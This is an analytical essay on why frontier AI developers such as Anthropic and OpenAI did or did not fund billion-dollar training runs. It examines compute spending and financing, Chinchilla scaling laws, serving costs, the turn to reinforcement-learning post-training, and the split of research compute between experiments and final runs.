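By March 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google about $3 billion, and a new funding round had just raised $3.5 billion, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Amazon-backed AI firm Anthropic valued at $61.5 billion after latest round*. As investment grew, so did Anthropic's spending on computing, which reached $7.33 billion in 2025, about three times the 2024 figure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) put it at $18.8 billion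 for the first nine months of 2026. The table compares this spending with the cost of a billion-dollar run.

| Period | Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure | $1 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | 230% |
| 2024 | about $2.4 billion | about 40% |
| 2025 | $7.33 billion | 14% |
| January to September 2026 | $18.8 billion | 5% |

The bills include the cost of serving customers, so the run's share of research compute would be higher than its share of the bills. In Denain and Wu's figures, all of a developer's final runs together took less than a quarter of research compute. By that standard, a billion-dollar run was impossible for Anthropic in 2023, would have been an extraordinary gamble in 2024, and would still have been a large commitment in 2025.

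Money had become much easier to raise by 2026, as Anthropic's prospectus shows. The company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, and on 30 June it still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Together, these holdings came to about $131.7 billion, only $9.4 billion less than the company had raised.

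Most of this money was new, however. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (2026) reported that Anthropic held $20.28 billion at the end of 2025. Its holdings grew by about $111 billion over the next six months, but its business generated only $3.9 billion of cash in that time, according to the newsletter thezvi. Nearly all the rest must have come from investors. The large balance in June therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic had spent years holding money it could have used for bigger runs.

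Anthropic raised money again in November. Its share offering brought in a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). With private sales of shares to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the total was more than $107 billion, WGCU reported. The founders received a small part of this by selling some of their own shares.

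### Whether money limits computing now

Anthropic has committed to spend far more money than it has. Its purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, totaled $895.4 billion in early November 2026. About half of this, $447.5 billion, is due before the end of 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Amazon's share comes from an April agreement in which Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

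Some of the total may never be spent. The Indian Express reported, for example, that the agreement with SpaceXAI is worth up to $120.5 billion, but that either side can cancel it at 90 days' notice after an initial period ending in early 2027. *Anthropic's S-1*, in which the share-trading firm Augment pieced together Anthropic's finances before the prospectus was public, gives the reported price of a contract with xAI as $1.25 billion a month. If that is right, Anthropic pays one supplier more each month than a billion-dollar run would cost.

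Anthropic has about $132 billion in hand but is still short of chips. It told investors that it has always worked in a "compute-constrained environment", with more demand from customers than it can serve. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). When demand exceeded its bookings in the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, which contributed to an operating loss for the quarter.

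Anthropic's capacity in any given month therefore depends mostly on what it expected more than a year earlier. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), buying too much capacity erodes a developer's margins, while buying too little leaves it unable to serve its customers. Anthropic chose to be careful. Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that it was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players" (quoted in taekim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). A shortage of chips in 2026 can thus result from caution about money in 2025, even at a company that has since raised more than it can quickly spend.

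Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic examines whether developers can keep financing this growth. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme. Lenders have since committed nearly that much. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for the five data centres. Anthropic doesn't have to raise the purchase price itself, but it has to persuade lenders that it will keep up the payments.

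Most of the lenders wanted a guarantee. Broadcom, which benefits when more of these machines are sold, promised to cover much of any loss on $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google gave similar support to the data centres. The remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part. Its lenders are also repaid last, so the guarantee explains only part of the difference in rates. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing at the leading developers.

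That seems right for the near term. Anthropic's commitments for the year from October 2026 total about $70 billion, roughly half of what it held even before the share offering. The longer term is less certain. The commitments due before the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year, while Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $68 billion. The guarantees also depend on the finances of larger companies. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep spending at that rate.

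The Information took the opposite view, naming capital rather than computing as the main bottleneck in its introduction to a panel with executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. It cited Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, and projected that meeting demand in 2030 could take nearly $7 trillion. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical gigawatt site at $38 billion. The two positions are compatible, because Anthropic can finance its next few gigawatts even if the whole industry can't finance more than a hundred.

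### When each limit applied

Until 2022, chip supply limited every developer, and capital also limited those without a very large company behind them. In 2023 investors became much more willing to pay, but Anthropic's entire computing bill for that year would have covered less than half of a billion-dollar run. From late 2024 to mid-2025, training time was the tightest limit. A developer with 100,000 H100s could spend a billion dollars on a run only if the run came within two months of the best length and nothing else ran on the cluster. GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are consistent with this, since each probably cost between a third of a billion and half a billion dollars.

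By 2026, a leading developer had enough chips, time and capital for a billion-dollar run. Chips are still scarce, but the scarcity now affects how a developer divides them among one large run, experiments and customers. A $10 billion run would be harder because it would occupy one of the world's largest sites for nearly eight months.

Given these limits, the risk of theft explains little of what held down spending in 2022. OpenAI's run on GPT-4's cluster cost about $80 million, and a run of the best length would have cost about $210 million at the same prices. Even if OpenAI had been certain that nobody could steal the model, it could sensibly have spent only that much. Fear of theft might have had more influence earlier, when companies were deciding how many chips to order. But it would have been a fairly weak reason to build a smaller cluster, since a company whose model is stolen can still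 use the cluster.

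## What a larger run buys

Even when a developer has enough chips, time and money for a bigger run, the run is worthwhile only if the developer expects the bigger model to earn more than its extra cost. Researchers can predict quite accurately how much better a bigger model will be at guessing the next word of a text. It is much harder to predict what customers will pay for the improvement, and companies have been making different bets on this since 2020.

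### How error falls with scale

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers measure its error, usually called the loss, by taking the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next and averaging this over a large body of text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A loss of 1.95 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in seven.

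A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model, the amount of text and the computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly at OpenAI, and found that the loss fell along remarkably smooth curves. For computation C, spent in the best way, the curve was

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

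Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11% reduction. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra computation into a bigger model. With a tenfold budget, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. They recommended this even though, in their results, the loss falls faster with extra text than with extra parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model also learns more from each token, so it needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss.

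OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and for the next two years other developers built bigger models on roughly the same amount of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that this was wasteful. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and argued that Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong by using one training schedule for every run, however much text it covered, and by relying on very small models. In the new results, parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. The fitted formula, for N parameters and D tokens, was

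loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the error a perfect model would still have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms come from the limited size of the model and the limited amount of text. Together they make up the reducible error, which developers can lower by spending more.

Training takes about 6ND operations, so ten times the computation means ten times the product of N and D. With these exponents, the best way to divide the increase is to use 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much text. The two terms then shrink as follows:

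size term: 2.83^(−0.34) ≈ 0.70

text term: 3.53^(−0.28) ≈ 0.70

Using ten times the computation cuts the reducible error by 30%, and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains by 30%. Halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the computation.

The total loss falls proportionally much less than the reducible error. With the budget Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, their largest model, the lowest achievable reducible error is about 0.24. Ten times the budget lowers it to 0.17, and the total loss goes from 1.93 to 1.86, a fall of less than 4%.

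Chinchilla tested their argument. It used about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but it had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. By the formula, dividing the computation better between parameters and tokens helped more than tripling it would have.

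The exact exponents are uncertain. Two other methods in the same paper gave slightly different growth rates for parameters and text, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the data, disputed the confidence intervals. This hardly affects the 30% reduction, which would be 28% if both exponents were 0.28 and 32% if both were 0.34. A bigger risk is that the formula fails for a billion-dollar run, which is far outside the range of models it comes from (at most 16 billion parameters).

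### From error to value

If OpenAI had spent a billion dollars at 2022 prices on GPT-4's run, instead of the roughly $80 million it cost to rent the computing power, the reducible error would have been about a third lower by the formula. How much that reduction matters depends on which mistakes it removes.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern compares a model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random with one that always gets it right. Any reader would notice the difference, yet the second model's average error is lower by less than 0.02 bits per character, because pronouns are a tiny part of any text. The average error mostly reflects easy words, so an ability that customers would pay for, such as keeping track of a long argument, may barely lower it.

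Gwern concluded that the last small reductions in error are the most valuable, since a model can only achieve them by understanding what it reads. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical essay on LessWrong, accepts that the loss will keep falling but predicts that models will just get better at producing text that sounds like reasoning, without becoming smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't. Both views are compatible with the same loss curve. Gwern expected a thousandfold increase over GPT-3's computation to cut the total loss by a little under 30%, but admitted to not knowing what abilities that would bring, and knew of nobody else who did.

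A developer still has to choose a budget. The rule is to keep enlarging the run until the last dollar adds only a dollar of value. Combined with the scaling law, this gives a simple formula. Let R be the reducible error, C the cost of the run, and v the value to the developer of lowering the loss by one unit. Along the best path, R falls in proportion to C^(−0.154), so another dollar lowers the error by 0.154 × R / C. Setting the value of that reduction equal to one dollar gives

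C = 0.154 × v × R

The best budget is about 15% of the value of removing all the remaining error, valued at the current rate. A $1 billion run makes sense if removing that error is worth at least $6.5 billion, and an $80 million run makes sense if it is worth at least about $520 million.

Error also gets more expensive to reduce. At ten times the budget, an extra dollar removes a fourteenth as much error, so each unit of error removed has to be worth 14 times as much to justify the spending. This is possible because that value, v, can jump when a model becomes reliable enough to do a whole job instead of helping with it. The 2022 commenter expected such a jump, thinking a billion-dollar model would be worth it once a $100 million model reached human level.

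### Why rich companies did not copy GPT-3 at once

In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), Andy Jones wondered why companies that could easily afford a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 didn't already have one. He estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment, so he thought it entirely plausible that one of them would spend $1 billion or more on a successor. He expected such projects within months.

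Jones considered what might stop companies from scaling up. The scaling curve might bend, since Kaplan and colleagues had expected their trend to break down at only about three times GPT-3's computation. Several companies scaling up a hundredfold at the same time could exhaust the supply of chips. He also considered a mild form of copying, in which many companies build models because trained models have no intellectual-property protection. Competition would then drive profits towards zero, and a company expecting little profit wouldn't spend a billion dollars. He doubted this mattered much while the models still had so many human-run systems to replace.

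Gwern's explanation, in the comments and in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, was disbelief in scaling. Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories at the time, was too focused on products to gamble on scale. DeepMind expected to reach general intelligence by inventing one component after another, much as if rebuilding a brain, and would scale up each only once it worked. OpenAI had less money than either and was betting that a simple method would keep improving with size. The response to GPT-3 fits this account. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) reports that many people scoffed at the waste of training a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on tests.

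Another commenter asked whether Google might be right, and whether a company that got there first could recover its costs before competitors caught up. Someone replied that even with a 30% chance that Google was right, it would be mad not to spend a billion dollars on the other 70% for a chance to be first with a trillion-dollar technology. That reply works only if being first is worth a lot, which the commenter had questioned.

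Jones was wrong about the timing. Nine months after his post, he called it "shrill" and wrote that persuading the people with the budgets was much harder than he had thought. In March 2022, nearly two years after GPT-3, Hoffmann and colleagues listed the largest conventional models. Of these, MT-NLG 530B used the most computation. Its parameter and token counts imply about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than three times GPT-3's computation.

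This supports disbelief as a reason for the delay. A tenfold increase over GPT-3 would have cost about $50 million, a trivial amount for Google, and would have needed far fewer chips than a billion-dollar run. However, Gwern inferred the laboratories' views from their published work, without access to their budget discussions. Disbelief also faded quickly. By 2022 Gwern thought both Google laboratories had moved "enormously" towards scaling, so disbelief explains the slow start after GPT-3 better than the later absence of billion-dollar runs.

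### The cost of serving a large model

Jones also mentioned the cost of running a big model, but didn't expect it to hold anyone back. That cost has mattered a good deal since.

Processing one token takes about 2N operations when the model is answering a customer and about 6N in training, because training also has to work out how to adjust each weight. If customers use T tokens over the model's lifetime, the total is

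training and serving = 6ND + 2NT

Once T is more than three times D, serving takes more computation than training. Both are proportional to N, so a popular model should have fewer parameters and be trained on more text to compensate. The table applies Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to three models with the same loss. The first takes the least computation to train.

| Parameters | Training text | Training computation | Computation per token served | Cheapest overall if T / D is |
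|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | below 1.25 |
| 1/2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1/2 | 1.25 to 20 |
| 1/4 | 11.5 | 2.9 | 1/4 | above 20 |

(D is the amount of text used for the first model.)

Halving the model's parameters while keeping the same loss adds only about 21% to the training computation and halves the computation per token served. Halving them again adds much more training computation. Below about a tenth of the original size, no amount of training text would be enough to reach the same loss.

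Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated the best model size for different levels of demand. They found that a developer expecting about a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule implies. They also trained 47 models and found that quality was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. Formulas fitted to ordinary ratios of text to parameters exaggerated the benefit of extra text at extreme ratios, so the last row of the table is probably too optimistic.

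This doesn't necessarily make the training run cheaper, because a smaller model needs more training computation to reach the same quality. But it does make the largest models less attractive to sell, because a tenfold increase in budget, split between parameters and text in the best way for training, makes every future answer 2.8 times as expensive. A developer could instead keep the number of parameters fixed and use the whole increase to train on more text. The reducible error would fall by 26% instead of 30%, without raising the cost of serving. A second tenfold increase used this way would reduce the error by only another 18%, and the developer would need 100 times as much text as it started with.

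### How much text a billion dollars needs

At $2 per chip-hour, a billion dollars buys about 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Extending Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates to that much compute gives a model with about 2.2 trillion parameters trained on 47 trillion tokens by one of their methods, and a model with about 1 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens by another. GPT-3 was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens. Kimi K2, an open model from a Chinese company, had been trained on about 15 trillion by 2025, according to a comment on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*.

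Jones had expected text to be plentiful. Using the older scaling law, he calculated that a model trained with 1,000 times GPT-3's computation would need 10 trillion tokens, and noted that the world's 130 million books alone would exceed that. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, the same computation would require about 33 trillion tokens, and a developer that wanted a smaller model that is cheaper to run would need even more. Hoffmann and colleagues also warned that more text probably helps only if it is of high quality.

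If the developer can't find more text and spends a tenfold budget entirely on parameters, the reducible error falls by about 25%, which isn't much worse than the 30% from the best split between parameters and text. But however large the model, the reducible error can't fall by more than 45%, because the part due to limited text doesn't change.

Developers can stretch a limited supply of text by reusing it. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on Wikipedia 3.4 times over, although the scaling law assumes that almost all the text is new. Developers can also have one model write text for another, but then it is hard to say how big the second model's training run was, because it arguably includes the first model's computation. The limited supply of text therefore makes a billion-dollar run harder to design and probably lowers its return, but there is no evidence that it has made such a run impossible.

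### GPT-4.5 and Grok 4

GPT-4.5 was the clearest test of whether more pre-training still works. OpenAI used about ten times as much computation for it as for GPT-4, which agrees with the estimate from its hardware. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, GPT-4.5 falls on or slightly above a trend drawn from Meta's Llama 3 models. Most of the difference between the Llama 3 models should come from scale, because Meta released eight text-only versions, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months in 2024, which left little time for training methods to improve.

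GPT-4.5 was still a commercial disappointment. In the Transformer newsletter article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that this was "a big disaster" from the company's point of view. Claude 3.6 Sonnet was a smaller model, an update of Anthropic's much cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

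These findings are compatible. GPT-4.5 improved about as much as expected for its size, but Anthropic had found a cheaper way to improve the ability customers were paying for. In the budget formula, R fell as predicted, but v was too low.

xAI's Grok 4 is harder to interpret. It used about 24 times as much computation as GPT-4, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller, Transformer reported. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy," he said. If he is right, xAI used a bigger run to make up for weaker methods, and the comparison reveals little about what OpenAI or Anthropic would have got for the same money. xAI itself doesn't seem to have been discouraged, given the 10-trillion-parameter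 model it has announced since.

### GPT-5 and reinforcement learning

OpenAI responded to GPT-4.5 by making a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning also teaches the model to work through a problem at length before answering.

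Before September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI illustrates this with $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. With new post-training methods, tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pre-training. In Epoch AI's example, tripling post-training would cost an extra $4 million and tripling pre-training an extra $400 million, so a developer could get the same improvement for a hundredth of the money. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and still match the old performance, though this estimate is based on limited data and varies between tests.

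OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. But each attempt at a problem requires running the model, and the compute this takes is proportional to the number of parameters. A bigger model makes each experiment slower and more expensive, and reinforcement learning needs many experiments as well as large sets of suitable problems. OpenAI was also losing ground to Anthropic in coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI took a smaller model and scaled up its post-training as far as it could in the time available.

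GPT-5 came out in August 2025. According to *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, its reasoning versions were clearly the best models of their class, and use of OpenAI's models went up. Many people in Washington nevertheless took the release as a sign that progress was stalling. They may have been expecting an improvement as large as GPT-4's. Until then, each new generation had used roughly 100 times the computation of the last, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5.

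Fear of theft is a poor explanation for the smaller size of GPT-5's final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so it was putting more money into models that could be stolen, even though less of it went to that run.

Developers can also spend money on longer reasoning when a customer asks a question, instead of on more training. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 500, the answer takes about 20 times as much computation. Developers pay for training once and it improves every answer, but they pay for longer reasoning with each question. Longer reasoning is therefore better value for rare, difficult problems, and more training is better for questions that millions of people ask. Reasoning costs more with a larger model, which is another reason developers moved to smaller ones in 2025.

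### Whether the returns have run out

One reading of these cases is that larger runs are no longer worth the money. A tenfold increase in computation now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, reduces an already small error by 30%, and may produce a model that performs worse than a cheaper rival. Growth in training computation slowed across the field. Epoch AI found that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much training computation as GPT-4 did.

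The other reading is that, for a while, developers found post-training a better use for their chips. Diminishing returns can't fully explain a change in 2025, because they had been part of the scaling laws since 2020. If tripling post-training is as useful as tripling pre-training, a developer should add post-training until it spends about as much on one as on the other. Post-training that starts at a hundredth of the total can grow a lot before then, but the gap closes quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training tenfold every four months, which would close a hundredfold gap in eight months. After that, any further improvement needs more of both. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, made the same prediction, writing that pre-training "isn't dead" but is waiting for reasoning to catch up.

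A shortage of chips made the alternative more attractive. OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, by You's estimate, and also needed them for customers and experiments. A pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times GPT-4's, would have used around half of them for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". He didn't expect a new run of that size before 2027. Such a run would cost about $1.6 billion at $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation.

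The two readings differ on whether developers will build bigger models again once they have more chips and have used up the easy gains from post-training. They will if the pause was temporary, but will keep models small if larger ones are no longer worth the expense.

Evidence from 2026 mostly favors larger runs. OpenAI seems to have used the same pre-trained model, with more and more post-training, for all its flagship releases from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, over about 18 months. Outsiders infer this from similarities in the models' knowledge of recent events. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, probably has a new and larger base. It was stronger than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for it, twice the price of GPT-5.4 and three times that of GPT-5.1. OpenAI evidently expected enough customers to pay for the improvement, which is more direct evidence of its value than any test score.

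The evidence has gaps. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of either model, a higher price may partly reflect a shortage of chips, and outsiders can't separate the effect of the larger base model from that of its post-training. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training computation than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but the prediction remains untested because there is no published estimate of their training computation.

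On balance, the temporary explanation fits better. GPT-4.5 performed as expected for its size, a much cheaper source of improvement appeared at about the same time, and OpenAI apparently went back to a larger model when it had more chips. The next tenfold increase may still not pay for itself. Even if developers reached 2,000 times GPT-4's computation, under the scaling law they would remove about 70% of GPT-4's reducible error, and only a very large rise in revenue could justify the cost.

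## Why most research compute goes to experiments

A developer that doubts whether the next tenfold increase in training will pay for itself can use the chips to look for better methods instead. Outside estimates suggest that three developers each used most of their research compute for something other than final training runs.

### Three estimates of the split

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final training runs and divided it by the company's total spending on research compute. Because developers pay for compute some months before they release a model, Denain and Wu matched each year's spending to models released about three months later.

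| Company | Period of spending | Models released | Research compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

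OpenAI's total is the least certain. It comes from documents shown to investors in September 2024, when the last quarter's figures were still projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but the second figure was one year's share of a cost amortised over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. If the period was four years, the total was $7 billion and final runs took about 7% of it. If OpenAI spent only $1 billion on research compute, final runs took 12% of the total.

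The total cost of OpenAI's final training runs depends mostly on GPT-4.5. Even if that model's run cost $1.19 billion, the top of its range, and the others cost about $90 million together, final runs would have taken only about 26% of research compute.

The totals for the two Chinese companies come from their prospectuses, and the uncertainty is in the cost of the runs. Denain and Wu converted FLOP to dollars with the formula from the opening section, using the peak speed of the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. They assumed $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and 15–35% utilisation in pre-training. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. Their article puts utilisation for reinforcement learning at 5–20% in one place and 1–10% in another, and the lower range would make the final runs more expensive. They drew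 50,000 random combinations of these inputs, using the same price and utilisation for every model within a draw so that errors wouldn't cancel out across models.

MiniMax's higher share for final runs is partly due to one product, the video generator Hailuo 02, which cost about $18 million to train (90% confidence interval $5 million to $51 million). Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2% (6.4% to 23.5%), close to those of the other two companies. That is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu removed the video models' final runs but left their experiments in the total. Video brought in a third of MiniMax's revenue. If it also used a third of the research compute, the share for the remaining models would be about 18%.

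The totals may also be too low. Epoch AI elsewhere puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone, which leaves nothing in the twelve-month total for the last quarter of 2024, so the 22.6% may be too high. Z.ai's total covers computing it bought from other companies but not the hardware it owns, so its true share for final runs is probably a little lower than reported.

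All these figures are shares of spending. Shares of FLOP would differ, because chips sit idle between experiments, when jobs fail, and while researchers look for bugs. If OpenAI's final runs used its chips twice as efficiently as its other work did, they would have accounted for about 17.5% of its FLOP.

"Experiments" is a loose name for the rest of the budget, which includes tests at many scales, text that models write for training other models, basic research, and models the company trained but never released. If an expensive run disappointed its developer and stayed unreleased, it would be in this part of the budget, and outsiders could easily miss it.

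### What developers have disclosed since

Newer figures cover research compute as a whole. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving them, according to press reports of its projections collected by Epoch AI. A final run costing $1 billion would have taken 24% of that research compute, a larger share than all of MiniMax's final runs together took of its own. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, but in September 2026 Epoch AI was still using the estimate for 2024 for the share that went to experiments.

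That month, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that developers regularly publish how they allocate their computing. About 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That figure doesn't separate final training runs from experiments.

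### Why experiments are worth the chips

A small run can show cheaply that an idea is bad. Suppose a developer plans a $1 billion run with a new method and can first test the method at a hundredth of the scale, for $10 million. If the method's failure would make the full run worthless, the test is worth paying for as long as it has more than a 1% chance of preventing that loss. Developers often call such tests "derisking runs". Failures cost more in bigger runs. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that leading developers may stick to proven methods while companies with less computing power take more risks.

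Experiments can also make the final run better. Take a developer that can afford a run of size 1. It can start the run now, or spend half the budget on experiments that make training k times as efficient and use the other half for the run. The second plan gives it the equivalent of a run of size

½ × k

The two plans are equal at k = 2. If the experiments more than double efficiency, the smaller run produces the better model.

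A method that doubles training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the size of the run. The developer can reuse it for the next model without paying for it again, whereas a run twice as large costs twice as much every time. The method also makes later experiments cheaper, so the same budget pays for more of them.

These gains build up if the developer divides its budget in the same way for every model. Let x be the share it spends on experiments and k the improvement they bring each time. Compared with a developer that puts everything into final runs and never improves its methods, its nth model gets the equivalent of

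(1 − x) × k^n

times as much training. The table gives the value of k at which the two developers are level.

| Share for the final run | Level at the first model | Level at the second model | Level at the third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 22.6% (MiniMax) | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 12.3% (Z.ai) | 8.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 9.6% (OpenAI) | 10.4 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Judged by the next model alone, OpenAI's split would make sense only if experiments made training more than ten times as efficient. The reinforcement-learning methods of late 2024 came close, with a saving in pre-training that Epoch AI estimated at roughly tenfold, but most innovations save much less. The split is easier to justify over several models. If experiments tripled training efficiency every year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the whole field, a developer with OpenAI's split would catch up with one that ran no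 experiments in a little over two years.

The calculation is too favourable to experiments, because a company that ran none could still use published methods. But it leaves out the value of some other items in the same budget, such as model-written text that the company can use directly to train its next model.

Researchers also need computing to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

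progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

"Labour" includes research done by AI systems. In this formula, the benefit of one more unit of compute is proportional to (labour / compute)^0.55. If AI assistance makes the staff four times as productive, an extra chip for experiments becomes about 2.1 times as useful, and its usefulness falls back to the old level only once research compute has also grown fourfold. Tadepalli concludes that a developer whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. As AI systems take over more of the research, demand for experiment chips should therefore increase, whatever happens to the final run.

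### When a small test is not enough

All of this assumes that results from small runs also hold for large ones, which isn't always true. For two years, developers misjudged how much text a big model needs because they relied on early scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues had derived from very small models.

Small tests can also make a good method look unimpressive. Epoch AI points out that the efficiency gain from the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, grows with the amount of computation used. A company that had tested it only on small models would have underrated it.

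Such methods require near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the largest training runs. Ten experiments at a tenth of the scale cost as much as the final run. OpenAI's 2024 research compute, excluding final runs, would have been enough for about 115 experiments at a tenth of GPT-4.5's cost, or more than 1,100 at a hundredth. If a developer can learn what it needs from experiments at a thousandth of the scale, a much larger part of the budget could go to the final run.

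It is unclear how much developers depend on large experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can make up for a lack of compute. In their basic model it can, which makes the two substitutes. But when they accounted for how large the leading models had become, compute and labour were complements, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. The answer therefore depends on whether experiments must grow with the leading models to remain informative.

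Economists often describe this with a formula that has a parameter ρ for how easily one input can replace the other. If both inputs have equal weight, it is

pace of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative and computing is fixed at its present level of 1, even unlimited labour can't raise the pace above 2^(−1/ρ). Estimates for American manufacturing suggest a ρ of about −0.4, which gives a ceiling of roughly six times today's pace. At −0.2 the ceiling is 32 times, and at zero there is none. (Tadepalli's formula is a version of the last case, with slightly different weights.)

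*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, discusses these numbers and argues that factories are a poor guide to AI research. AI researchers can run smaller experiments, design them better and stop bad ones early, options that a washing-machine factory doesn't really have. Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. If that's right, very good researchers could replace a good deal of the compute now used for experiments. However, Forethought calls the essay a rough note and doesn't measure ρ directly.

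### Whether experiments or final runs have grown faster

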